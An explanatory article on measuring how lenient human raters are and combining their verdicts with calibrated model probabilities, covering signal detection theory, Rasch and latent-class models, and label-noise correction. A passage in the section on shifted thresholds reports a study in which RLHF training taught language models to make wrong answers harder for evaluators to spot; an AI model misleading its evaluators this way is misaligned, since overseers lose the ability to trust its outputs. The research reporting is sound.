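# Combining lenient human judgments with calibrated model judgments

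## Lenient raters, calibrated models and the question of combining them

People who judge other people's work or the output of AI systems often err more in one direction than the other. For example, examiners pass candidates who should fail, and workers who check AI-written answers approve wrong ones. A model can judge the same cases and attach a probability to each. An organisation that uses both has two imperfect judgments of every case and needs a way to combine them.

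A rater checks an AI system's answers to factual questions, marks each one correct or incorrect, and approves most of them. A model reads the same answers and gives each a probability of being correct. The rater approves one answer to which the model gives 30%. How likely that answer is to be correct depends on how often she approves wrong answers, and on whether about 30% of the answers to which the model gives 30% are in fact correct. Her mark can't be averaged with the model's probability as it stands because it isn't a number, and always siding with her would ignore how lenient she is.

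Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the lenient rater accepts 95% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones.

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 570 | 200 | 770 |
| Rejected | 30 | 200 | 230 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The base rate, which is the true share of good cases, is 60% here. Her true-acceptance rate is 95% and her false-acceptance rate is 50%, so she accepts 77% of answers overall, which is 17 points too high. An answer she accepts is correct 74% of the time, only modestly better than the 60% for an answer picked at random. Her rejections are rarer and much more informative, since 200 of the 230 answers she rejects are wrong. When she disagrees with the model, her rejection of an answer it rates as probably correct is therefore stronger evidence than her acceptance of one it rates as probably wrong.

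The same problem arises when teachers and examiners grade students, and a generous mark passes work that does not meet the standard. In emergency triage, where nurses sort arriving patients by urgency, a lenient nurse rates a patient as less urgent than they are, and the patient waits longer than they should. Companies that train AI systems pay people to label outputs as good or bad, then train the system to produce more of whatever the labellers approve.

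### What counts as leniency

Leniency is a systematic tendency to judge cases more favourably than they deserve, and severity is the opposite. Medical educators call lenient examiners doves and severe ones hawks. According to *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*, a review of practical exams for medical students, differences in stringency between examiners have accounted for up to 45% of the variance in results.

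Leniency raises the false-acceptance rate in yes/no verdicts and shifts scores upward. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of the shift in scores. It reanalyses an experiment in which online workers each typed out ten pages of text from hard-to-read images. Supervisors saw a worker's result on one random page and rated the whole performance from 0 to 100. When they knew that the rating would set the worker's bonus, they gave 9.7 points more for the same observed result. The slope of the ratings hardly changed, so supervisors were more generous by about the same amount across the whole range. Subtracting about ten points would undo the average effect of the bonus.

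The individual ratings would still not be good, because the supervisors were also noisy. They gave very different scores to workers with identical results. The observed page and the bonus together explained 27% of the variation in the human ratings, compared with 99% of the variation in ratings from GPT-5-mini, a language model that received the same information. Averaging several raters' scores for the same case reduces this random noise, but it does not reduce leniency that the raters share.

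Central tendency is a different fault, the habit of rating near the middle of the scale. When Rilke and Sliwka had GPT-5-mini rate the workers on five grades from "Unsatisfactory" to "Outstanding", it gave 56.5% of them the middle grade. Such a rater marks weak work too high and strong work too low, so someone who checks only the weak work may mistake the fault for leniency. Some bunching is justified, however. A supervisor who has seen one page in ten should pull an extreme result back towards the average, as the best statistical estimate in this experiment does.

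Raters can also show a halo effect, which *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017), an overview of research on human scoring, describes as giving similar ratings on conceptually distinct criteria. For example, a rater might give a fluent essay a high mark for accuracy because it is fluent. Unlike an offset that raises every score equally, a halo varies with the piece of work, so subtracting one number from every score can't remove it. This is a real concern for AI-written answers because almost all of them are fluent.

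A rater who gives high scores may be lenient or may have received good work. Eckes distinguishes comparing raters with one another from comparing them with an external criterion, and warns that raters can agree closely and still be inaccurate. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) compared 15 raters with one another, using their scores for news summaries in a data set from OpenAI. They found three raters consistently more lenient than the rest and three more severe. But most of the 15 gave the top score of 7 very often, which they say might reflect good summaries or raters who could not tell the levels apart. Comparing raters only with one another cannot reveal leniency they all share. That requires a reference standard, the best available truth against which to check both raters and models, such as an expert panel, a later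 outcome or a verified answer.

### A shifted threshold or a lost ability

A colleague who accepted 77% of answers by rolling dice would have the same overall acceptance rate as the rater in the example. But he would be as likely to accept a wrong answer as a correct one, so his verdicts would be worthless. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how observers detect faint signals, can distinguish these cases. In this theory, each answer makes an impression on the rater, who accepts the answer if the impression is stronger than some threshold. Correct answers make stronger impressions on average, but some wrong answers make stronger ones than some correct answers do. Wherever the threshold is, the rater will therefore accept some wrong answers or reject some correct ones.

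The theory measures how far apart the two sets lie (sensitivity, d′) and where the threshold sits relative to the midpoint between them (the criterion, c). In the usual version with equal spreads, which Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply to language models, both follow from the true-acceptance rate H and the false-acceptance rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

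Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For the rater in the example, z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.50) is 0, which gives d′ = 1.64 and c = −0.82. The negative c means her threshold is lenient. Her colleague who rolls dice has a d′ of zero.

If training moved her threshold to the neutral point but did not improve her ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, she would accept 79% of correct answers and 21% of wrong ones. Her mistakes would fall from 230 to about 205, and even the best possible threshold would leave nearly 200. Leniency therefore explains why she mostly errs by accepting wrong answers, but it accounts for few of her mistakes. The rest come from her limited ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, which moving the threshold cannot improve.

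Adjustment has limits even for the part of the problem it can correct. A bare tick does not record how strong the rater's impression was. An analyst who knows her two rates can correct the total or give each tick less weight, but cannot tell which 200 of the 770 ticked answers are wrong. Identifying them takes information from another source, which is the main reason for bringing in a model.

Experiments support the idea that sensitivity and the criterion can change separately. Dong and colleagues point to two language models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, that had nearly the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64) at deciding when to use a software tool, although one rarely called the tool and the other called it on most examples. On their own test, they then shifted the criterion of several models, either by altering a model's internal activations or by training a model on the outputs of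 its altered copy. Training on the altered copy's outputs produced no significant change in sensitivity. Training on correct answers raised sensitivity and also shifted the criterion.

People can shift in the same way. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 participants to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles, with 70% of the extracted answers correct. Participants who had the full article accepted 71.5% of the answers. Those who instead read an explanation from a language model prompted to justify the answer accepted 86.5%. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so reporting only accuracy would have hidden this change. Based on the published averages, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from about 26% to about 60%, while d′ fell only from about 2.0 to 1.8. These estimates use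 group averages, and the second d′ depends on a true-acceptance rate close to 100%, where d′ is sensitive to small changes in the rate. Still, most of the difference seems to come from a lower threshold for accepting answers.

In other cases, raters become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people, or a model imitating people, approve. They gave evaluators three minutes to check an answer about a long passage. After one version of this training, the evaluators accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41%, although the model had barely become more accurate. Their overall error rate rose from 43% to 58.5%. Unless most of the answers were wrong, people who approve more than half of the answers they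 see and err that often are doing no better than chance. The models were small by present standards, but the mechanism does not depend on size, because the training rewarded whatever made wrong answers hard to spot.

A rater's threshold can also be related to their skill, which complicates any plan to correct only the threshold. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) examined 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments that assigned patients to radiologists more or less at random. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases, whereas they would have missed fewer if radiologists differed only in their thresholds. They argue that less skilled radiologists diagnose pneumonia more readily because they are unsure and because they consider a missed case far worse than an unnecessary diagnosis (6.7 times as bad, for the average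 radiologist). In their model, skill accounts for 39% of the variation in decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes. Forcing every radiologist to the same diagnosis rate could therefore do harm, because leniency is sometimes a sensible way for a less skilled rater to compensate for uncertainty.

### What calibration promises, and what it leaves out

The first property that matters in the model is calibration. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, introduce it as an answer to how to interpret a predicted probability. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that 70% of the cases to which it gives 70% turn out good by the reference standard. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Framework*, write this as X = E(Y | X), where X is the forecast, Y is 1 for a good case and 0 for a bad one, and E(Y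 | X) is the average of Y among cases with that forecast.

Calibration is a weaker requirement than it seems. If a model gives each of 1,000 answers a 60% chance of being correct, and 600 are correct, it is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding about any single answer. A second model gives 90% to 500 answers, of which 450 are correct, and 30% to the other 500, of which 150 are correct. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its scores separate the answers that need little checking from those that need a lot.

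The difference between the two models has several names. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) calls it sharpness or refinement, and notes that calibration becomes harder to achieve as predictions become more informative. For calibrated forecasts, it can be measured by their variance, which Satopää and colleagues show grows with the information behind the forecasts, up to the variance of the truth. In the running example, that maximum is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The constant model scores 0, the two-pile model scores 0.09, and only a model that always gave 0% or 100% and was always right would reach 0.24. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) makes the same point about people who judge whether images show blast cells, a kind of immature blood cell. If half the images show blast cells, someone who answers 50% every time has perfect calibration and a resolution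 of zero.

The usual calibration scores can favour a model that always predicts the base rate, even though it is useless for judging individual cases. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) reports that, on all calibration measures known before its own, always predicting the base rate scores at least as well as reporting the true probabilities. With a limited number of test cases, even true probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by chance, and these differences tend to be smaller for a constant forecast. A good calibration score on its own is therefore weak evidence that a model can help with individual cases, and it is no evidence if the test used the wrong target, such as raters' approval instead of the truth.

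### The direction of a bias and its size

Knowing that a rater is too generous may not be enough to correct for it. Suppose an analyst knows only that the rater accepted 77% of the answers and that she accepts 95% of correct ones. The share of answers that are correct would be 72% if she accepts 30% of wrong answers, but only 28% if she accepts 70% of them. Knowing that she is generous therefore leaves nearly the whole range of true shares possible. The true share could even be higher than 77%. If she accepted just 10% of wrong answers, it would be 79%, because she would have rejected more correct answers than she accepted wrong ones.

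The size of the bias is also less stable than its direction. Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved many wrong answers both before and after the model's training, but a correction fitted to the earlier answers would have been 24 points too small for the later ones. In the study by Irons and colleagues, the explanations affected acceptance mainly for answers that summarised or listed several things, and only slightly for simple facts such as a location. A single estimate of leniency will therefore be wrong for some of the material even if it is right on average.

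The model gave the disputed answer at the start a 30% chance of being right, and how far a rater's tick should raise that figure depends almost entirely on how lenient the rater is. If the model is calibrated and its mistakes are independent of the rater's, a tick from a rater who accepts one in ten wrong answers should raise it to about 80%, while a tick from a rater who accepts nine in ten should raise it to only about 31%.

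## Measuring how lenient raters are

To know how much a rater's tick is worth, an organisation has to measure her false-acceptance rate, which her overall acceptance rate doesn't reveal.

### Cases with known answers

The most direct way to measure a rater's leniency is to mix answers that someone has already checked into her ordinary work, without telling her which ones they are. If she accepts 25 of 50 wrong answers, her estimated false-acceptance rate is 50%, with a 95% interval from about 37% to 63%. If she accepts 100 of 200, the interval runs from about 43% to 57%. Narrowing it to five points either way takes nearly 400 wrong answers for each rater. A rater who rejects all 50 wrong answers could still have a false-acceptance rate of about 7%.

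Fifty wrong answers are too few for most purposes. Suppose the rater accepts 77% of all answers and 95% of the correct ones. If the interval for the share of wrong answers the rater accepts is 37% to 63%, then between 43% and 69% of all answers could be correct.

Finding bad cases can take a lot of checking when they are rare. If 5% of answers are wrong, an organisation would have to verify about 1,000 random answers to find 50 wrong ones. It can instead collect fixed numbers of good and bad cases from wherever it can find them, which *Binary diagnostic tests*, a chapter from a biostatistics course, calls a case-control design. Such a test set can't be used to estimate the base rate, because the organisation chose the mix of good and bad cases.

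The seeded cases also have to resemble the real ones. Obvious mistakes will make a rater look stricter than she is, and old mistakes may no longer be typical. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted far more wrong answers after the model's training than before it. Adding raters doesn't make the cases more representative. If 15 raters judge the same 50 wrong answers, there are 750 verdicts but only 50 answers, and if those answers are unusually persuasive, all 15 raters will look more lenient than they are.

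Mistakes in the reference standard matter most for strict raters. Suppose 5% of the answers labeled wrong are actually correct. A rater who accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones would appear to accept 9.5% of wrong ones, nearly double her real rate. If she really accepted 50% of wrong answers, the same mislabeling would add only about two points.

### Overlapping raters

Without verified answers, analysts can still compare raters who have judged the same cases. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model from educational testing. For pass/fail verdicts it is

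ln[P / (1 − P)] = θ − δ − ρ

where P is the probability that the rater passes the case, θ is the quality of the case, δ is the difficulty of the criterion and ρ is the severity of the rater. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a pass, and its unit is the logit. For scales with several grades, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish use the same formula for each step from one grade to the next, with an extra term for how reluctant the rater is to take that step.

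For a case of average quality on a criterion of average difficulty, θ and δ are both zero. A rater who is one logit lenient (ρ = −1) has odds of e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, of passing such a case, which is a pass rate of 73%. A rater who is one logit severe (ρ = 1) passes 27%. The difference is much smaller for excellent work. At θ = 4, the lenient rater passes 99% and the severe one 95%, so the choice of rater matters most for borderline cases.

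Differences between real raters can be much larger than this. In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Eckes analysed essays from a German language test, which 18 extensively trained raters had marked on a four-grade scale. The most severe and the most lenient rater were 4.64 logits apart, almost a third of the full spread in candidates' ability. For an average candidate, those two raters differed by more than one grade.

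The formula separates a rater's severity from the quality of the work they marked, which raw averages can't do. Two of the 18 raters had almost the same average mark, 3.45 and 3.48. After Eckes adjusted for the candidates each had marked, the averages were 3.15 for the first, a severe rater who had received good essays, and 3.94 for the second, a lenient rater who had received weak ones.

This works only if shared cases connect all the raters, directly or through other raters. In Eckes's data, one rater re-marked two essays from each of the other 17. Without that rater, the others would have formed three groups with no essays in common, and nobody could have told whether a group with low marks had severe raters or weak candidates.

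The formula also assumes that every rater is more likely to pass better work. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) points out that this amounts to assuming all raters are competent, even if their pass rates differ. Someone who accepts 77% of answers at random would appear lenient rather than incompetent. To detect such raters, analysts compare each rater's marks with those the formula predicts. Eckes uses a fit statistic that should be close to 1 and rises when a rater's marks are erratic.

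### Why shared leniency stays invisible

A more serious limit follows from the formula itself. Suppose an analyst has found values of θ, δ and ρ that fit a set of ratings. Now add the same constant c to the severity of every rater and to the quality of every case. The right-hand side becomes

(θ + c) − δ − (ρ + c) = θ − δ − ρ

which is what it was before. Every probability stays the same, so the new values fit the ratings exactly as well as the old ones, and collecting more ratings can't change that.

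For example, three raters with severities of −1, 0 and +1 logits who judge average work will pass 73%, 50% and 27% of it. They would pass the same shares if all three were two logits more lenient and the work were two logits worse. Analysts settle this ambiguity by convention. Eckes set the average severity of his raters to zero, which makes the average rater neutral by definition. Under this convention, the average teacher in a school has a severity of zero even if all the teachers grade optimistically.

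To determine c, an analyst needs an anchor, something whose position on the scale doesn't depend on the raters. A few cases of known quality are enough if the same raters judge them without knowing which cases these are.

The same ambiguity affects trends over time. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 recorded job interviews that an AI agent conducted between March and August 2026. One reviewer scored alone until late May, when a second, stricter reviewer took over about half of each batch. Their scores differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the same batches, and the raw scores levelled off when the second reviewer started. After adjustment for this difference, the agent's score had risen by 0.53 standard deviations.

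That adjustment assumes each reviewer's severity stayed constant. If both had grown more lenient together, the agent would have seemed to improve when it hadn't. Zhang and Esposito therefore also looked at evidence outside the ratings. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, which supports the direction of the trend but not its size.

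### What adjustment changes in practice

Adjusting for severity can change which AI system looks best. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the many-facet model to 6,312 ratings that OpenAI had collected to compare 19 sources of news summaries, including several trained models and human-written references. On raw averages, T5 scored highest among the trained models. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written references. They conclude that some sources had looked good only because lenient raters scored them.

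The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The researchers could not fit one model to all 19 sources, so they fitted a separate one to each, with its own arbitrary zero point. Most raters also scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so differences in severity should have largely cancelled out in the raw averages. That makes a big change in the ranking harder to explain. The researchers had no reference standard to show which ranking was right, and they describe the work as a proof of concept.

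The many-facet model can also treat a machine as another rater. Xiao (2026), in *New Publication*, summarises a study with Richard Patz and Mark Wilson on tests scored jointly by people and machine-learning systems. Systematic bias caused more error in the estimates of students' ability than random inconsistency in the machine's scores did. Combining the two kinds of rater helped most when they had opposite biases, which partly cancelled out. An organisation with lenient raters can't rely on this cancellation, because a machine trained on their scores would probably be lenient too.

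Xiao and two co-authors also linked rater-scored questions to multiple-choice questions in data from a mathematics test, and this stabilised the scale when few answers had several ratings. Multiple-choice questions have a fixed key, so a rater's leniency can't affect their scores. They can therefore serve as the missing anchor, provided that both kinds of question test the same ability.

### Estimating error rates from agreement alone

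Latent-class models, which statisticians developed for medical tests and other imperfect judgments, are meant to work without known answers. They use a true-acceptance rate and a false-acceptance rate for each rater instead of a single severity, so they can distinguish a lenient rater from one who accepts at random.

Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the best-known version. The analyst starts with a guess at the truth about each case, such as the majority verdict, and calculates each rater's two rates against that guess. Because the rates show how reliable each verdict is, the analyst can use them to better estimate the probability that each case is good. The analyst repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing much. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) recommends sampling training labels from the final probabilities instead of taking the majority verdict, so that the labels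 reflect the remaining uncertainty.

The method can't work with only two judges, because there are more unknowns than independent counts. Suppose a second judge rates the same 1,000 answers as the lenient rater from the earlier example, and accepts 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. If the two judges' mistakes are independent, both accept 496 answers, only the first accepts 274, only the second accepts 64 and neither accepts 166. These four counts must add up to 1,000, so only three are independent. But there are five unknowns, which are the base rate and each judge's rates of accepting correct and wrong answers.

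The same four counts would also result if 800 of the answers were correct, the first judge accepted 90.5% of the correct ones and 23% of the wrong ones, and the second accepted 68% and 8%. No one could tell from the verdicts alone whether the first judge's false-acceptance rate was 50% or 23%.

Adding judges or groups of cases can give at least as many independent counts as unknowns. With R judges and S groups, there are S(2ᴿ − 1) independent counts and S + 2R unknowns, as long as each judge has the same two rates in every group.

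| Judges | Groups of cases | Independent counts | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 9 |

The design with three judges appears in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, which counts seven unknowns against seven independent facts. The design with two judges and two groups comes from Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*. In terms of raters, the probability that both judges accept a case is

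H₁H₂π + F₁F₂(1 − π)

where π is the base rate in the group, and H and F are each judge's true-acceptance and false-acceptance rates. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the assumptions behind this design. The base rates must differ between the groups, the tests must perform equally well in both, and their errors must be independent once the truth is known.

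The requirement of equal performance is hard to meet with human raters. An organisation might use answers on an easy topic and a hard topic as its two groups, since their base rates will differ. But raters may well be more lenient on the hard topic, where mistakes are harder to spot. Choosing two groups that are equally hard to judge avoids this problem, but their base rates may then be so similar that the second group adds little information.

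Even with enough counts, two solutions usually fit equally well. *Use of latent class models to accommodate inter-laboratory variation* calls them mirror images, because one swaps good and bad throughout. In the running example, the mirror image has a base rate of 40% and a rater who accepts 50% of correct answers and 95% of wrong ones. Analysts can normally rule out the mirror image by assuming that raters accept good cases more often than bad ones.

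Conditional independence, the assumption that judges' mistakes are unrelated once the truth about a case is known, is much harder to defend. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are correct, and 200 of the 400 wrong ones are so fluent that three raters all accept them. If the raters make no other mistakes, they all accept the same 800 answers and reject the same 200. A latent-class model will estimate that 80% of the answers are correct and that the raters are perfect, although each rater accepts half of the wrong answers. The model also fits the data perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal the error.

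Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how much correlated mistakes can distort estimates of error rates. They had seven language models judge whether answers to reasoning questions were correct, and asked each model ten times about every answer. On the half of their data with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, the ten verdicts contained only as much information as one or two independent ones. In 42 settings, they then fitted a latent-class model that assumed independence. Its 95% intervals never contained the false-acceptance rate calculated from human labels, and it underestimated the total error rate every time.

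Their own version of the method allows for correlated errors. On the balanced data, its intervals contained the right false-acceptance rate about 90% of the time, but they averaged 53 points wide, too wide to correct anyone's verdicts. Different people will share fewer mistakes than repeated answers from one language model, which are an extreme case. But people are often lenient for the same reasons, such as fluent writing or a reluctance to fail anyone, so their false acceptances are likely to overlap.

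### A calibrated model as the anchor

A calibrated model can supply the missing anchor. Among cases to which it gives probability p, a share p are good. If the rater's mistakes are independent of the model's, she accepts a share H of those good cases and a share F of the bad ones, whatever p is. Her acceptance rate at p is therefore

pH + (1 − p)F = F + (H − F)p

which is a straight line. Its value at p = 0 is her false-acceptance rate and its value at p = 1 is her true-acceptance rate.

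Suppose she accepts 59% of the answers the model gives a probability of 20% and 86% of those it gives 80%. The line rises 27 points as p rises by 0.6, so its slope is 0.45. Extending it by 0.2 in each direction changes the acceptance rate by 9 points, which gives 50% at p = 0 and 95% at p = 1. These are the rater's two rates in the running example, although nobody has checked any of these answers against the truth.

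The method needs more cases than seeding does, but they are cheaper. About 355 verdicts at each of the two probabilities would give as precise an estimate of the false-acceptance rate as 200 verified wrong answers, and an organisation may already have thousands of such verdicts from ordinary work. Verified cases are still needed to check the model's calibration, but one check can serve for every rater who judges the same kind of material.

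A model that gives every answer 60% can't serve as an anchor, because a single point doesn't determine a line. An overconfident model will distort the estimates. If the answers it rates at 20% and 80% are actually correct 35% and 65% of the time, the same rater would accept 66% and 79% of them. A line fitted to the model's ratings would then give her a false-acceptance rate of 61% and a true-acceptance rate of 84%, so she would seem more lenient and less discerning than she is.

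The worst case is a model that has learned to predict the rater's approval instead of the truth. If it predicts her approval well, she accepts 20% of the answers it rates at 20% and 80% of those it rates at 80%. The line of her acceptance rate against the model's ratings then runs from 0% to 100%. She looks perfectly accurate however lenient she is, so a straight line does not prove that the method has worked.

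Mistakes that the rater and the model share also make the rater look less lenient than she is. Suppose fluency makes both more likely to rate a wrong answer as correct, so that she accepts 40% of the wrong answers the model rates at 20%, but 60% of the wrong answers it rates at 80%. If there are equally many answers at each probability, her real false-acceptance rate is 44%, but the estimate from the line is 39%. In this example, the line also gives a true-acceptance rate slightly above 100%, which would alert a careful analyst to the problem. With three or more probabilities, an analyst can also check whether the points follow a curve instead of a straight line.

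Educational researchers have used machine scores as a reference for human ones. Shin, Wolfe and Wilson (2019), in *Human rater monitoring with automated scoring engines*, measured individual raters against automated scores. They warned that automated scores might not be stable enough to serve as a reference, because developers fit most scoring systems to particular data sets. They had only one data set, so they could not test how much this matters.

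### When people pass work that is mostly right

Raters can also be lenient by applying a looser definition of a good case than their instructions give. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (August 2026) tested this in *Averaging Bias* with LLM judges, which are large language models that check outputs. They studied whether summaries are faithful to their source documents. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, but they suspected that people pass a summary when most of its sentences are faithful.

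Five LLM judges marked every sentence in four collections of summaries. Each summary already had an overall label of faithful or unfaithful. Each judge's marks for a summary were then combined in two ways. The minimum follows the strict rule, so a summary with one bad sentence out of three scores 0. The mean gives partial credit, so the same summary scores 0.67. If people follow the strict rule and the judges are accurate enough, the overall labels should correlate more strongly with the minimum than with the mean.

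The table gives the correlations for Qwen3-32B, the largest judge, and the number of judges for which the mean did better. The last column shows the results of a manual audit, in which an annotator reviewed summaries that were labelled faithful but contained a sentence all five judges had flagged.

| Collection | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | Judges favouring the mean | Flagged sentences confirmed unfaithful |
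|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 24 of 27 |

The audit is good evidence that some summaries labelled faithful contain real errors, but it doesn't give a false-acceptance rate because it covered only accepted summaries. In the running example, 26% of accepted answers are wrong and the rater accepts 50% of wrong answers. An audit of accepted answers alone would give only the first figure. The researchers also did the annotation themselves, though without seeing the judges' marks or the original labels.

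The correlations are harder to interpret because a judge's mistakes distort the minimum more than the mean. A single false alarm turns a faithful summary's minimum into 0. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how often a judge could be wrong before the test became invalid, and compared this limit with each judge's error rate on 25 summaries per collection. All the estimated error rates were within the limit. But the 95% intervals extended beyond it for all five judges on AggreFact-CNN, where the limit was 17.5%, and for three of them on AggreFact-Other.

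HaluEval has the clearest gap in the correlations and no such limit, but it may not measure human leniency. It consists of 10,000 reference summaries, which count as faithful, and 10,000 versions with invented content, so its labels seem to reflect how the summaries were made rather than anyone's overall impression of them. The errors in the reference summaries are real, and many are stray website text, but they aren't evidence that a reader noticed an error and excused it.

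Small gaps elsewhere don't rule out lenient annotators either. In a simulation based on AggreFact-CNN, the mean did better by only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels followed the looser rule.

A second test in the same study used human labels for individual sentences. Zhang and colleagues split each sentence into about five claims and had the judges check every claim. The mean of the claim scores correlated better with the human labels than the minimum did for all five judges on both data sets. For Qwen3-32B on one of them, the correlations were 0.47 for the mean and 0.34 for the minimum. One sentence that people had passed said a resolution had unanimous support, when the source showed only a majority. But when the researchers checked 20 sentences in which all five judges had flagged a claim, they confirmed only nine errors, so mistakes by the judges may explain part of the gap.

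The audits make it likely that people pass some work that is only mostly right, but they don't establish how often. If an organisation's seeded cases are wrong from beginning to end, a rater may reject nearly all of them and still pass most long answers that contain a single false claim. The test set should therefore include such answers about as often as they occur in the rater's ordinary work.

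## What the model's judgment is calibrated to

A model can be used to measure raters' leniency only if its probabilities match how often answers are correct. They may instead match how often raters approve of answers, and developers call the model calibrated in both cases. If the labels came from lenient raters, a model perfectly calibrated to those labels will overestimate how often answers are correct by as much as the raters do.

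### How a model learns leniency

Suppose a developer trains a model on the ticks of the rater in the running example, who accepts 95% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. The model never sees the truth, so it learns to predict her ticks. If it learns her habits perfectly, its output q for a group of similar answers, of which a share p are correct, is the share of them that she accepts. This follows the same straight line as before:

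q = 0.50 + 0.45p

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves the general formula, which also allows the rater's error rates to differ from case to case.

| Share of answers that are correct (p) | Model's output (q) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 59% |
| 30% | 63.5% |
| 60% | 77% |
| 100% | 95% |

These outputs are perfectly calibrated to the rater, who accepts 77% of the answers that the model scores at 77%. But an answer that is certain to be wrong still scores 50%, so an organisation that accepts answers scoring at least 50% would accept every answer. To accept only answers that are more likely right than wrong, it would have to set the threshold at 72.5%.

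A model whose probabilities match the truth can become lenient in the same way if a developer adjusts them to match the rater's ticks. Answers that it correctly gave a 30% chance of being right will move to 63.5%. According to *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), recalibrating a model towards annotators' agreement can make its calibration to the truth worse.

Predicting the raters' judgments is the right aim when the goal is to learn what people prefer. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recalibrates LLM judges for this purpose, using a small number of human ratings. If the raters were checking facts instead, and were lenient, the recalibrated judge would be lenient too.

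The straight-line method of measuring leniency can't detect the problem, because a model that predicts the rater's approval makes her look perfectly accurate. The only warning sign is that the model never gives a probability below 50%, but that could also happen if the model was given only good work.

### Recovering the truth from a lenient model

An analyst who knows the rater's true-acceptance rate H and false-acceptance rate F can turn the formula round:

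p = (q − F) / (H − F)

A score of 77% becomes (0.77 − 0.50) / 0.45, or 60%. The correction fails if H and F are equal, because the ticks then contain no information about the truth. Dividing by 0.45 also magnifies errors, so a two-point error in the score becomes an error of more than four points in the result.

Errors in F matter even more. If F is estimated from 50 known wrong answers and could be anywhere from 37% to 63%, a score of 59% that should become 20% could become anything from 38% down to −13%. If the result is negative, the analyst can at least see that something is wrong with the estimates.

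An analyst can sometimes estimate the two rates from the model's scores. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) shows that this works if some cases are perfectly clear and the model predicts the raters accurately. In the running example, the model gives 50% to answers that are certainly wrong and 95% to answers that are certainly correct, which are the rater's two rates. If even the worst answers have a 10% chance of being correct, the lowest score is 54.5%, so the analyst will overestimate the rater's false-acceptance rate by 4.5 points.

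*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* estimates the rates either from three or more raters, or from two raters and groups of cases with different model scores. The second design resembles Hui and Walter's and has the same weakness, since raters may be more lenient in one group than in another.

Correcting the model's scores with one acceptance rate for correct answers and one for wrong answers isn't enough if the rater's leniency depends on the case. Suppose the rater accepts 95% of correct answers, 80% of fluent wrong answers and 20% of clumsy wrong answers. A model calibrated to this rater's judgments would give 83% to a fluent answer with a 20% chance of being correct, and 72.5% to a clumsy answer with a 70% chance. Using an average false-acceptance rate of 50% to convert these scores back into chances of being correct gives 73% for the fluent answer and 50% for the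 clumsy one, so the answer less likely to be correct still ranks higher.

*LWCal* (2026) instead gives less weight to labels that the model's score contradicts. This can help when the model learned from better labels than the ones used to calibrate it. But a model trained on the lenient rater's ticks never scores an answer below 50%, so the method would give less weight only to her rejections, which are more reliable than her ticks.

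### From scores to probabilities

When verified answers are available, an analyst can calibrate the model to them directly. The analyst first gets a score from the model by asking it for a probability, reading off the probability it assigns to the word "correct", or asking for a verdict many times and counting the verdicts.

Maia Polo and colleagues use the last two methods. Reading off the probability is exact and takes little compute, but the model has to give its verdict without reasoning first, because once it has written out an argument, the probability reflects that particular argument. Repeated sampling avoids this by averaging over many arguments, but it takes more compute, and ten samples can only give a score in steps of ten points.

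A model can give the same answer repeatedly and still be wrong. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three language models mark 165 assignments five times each. Every model gave nearly the same marks each time, but its marks for very weak and very strong work typically differed from the human marks by more than ten points. Some of the consistency was to be expected, because the researchers used the setting that makes outputs least variable.

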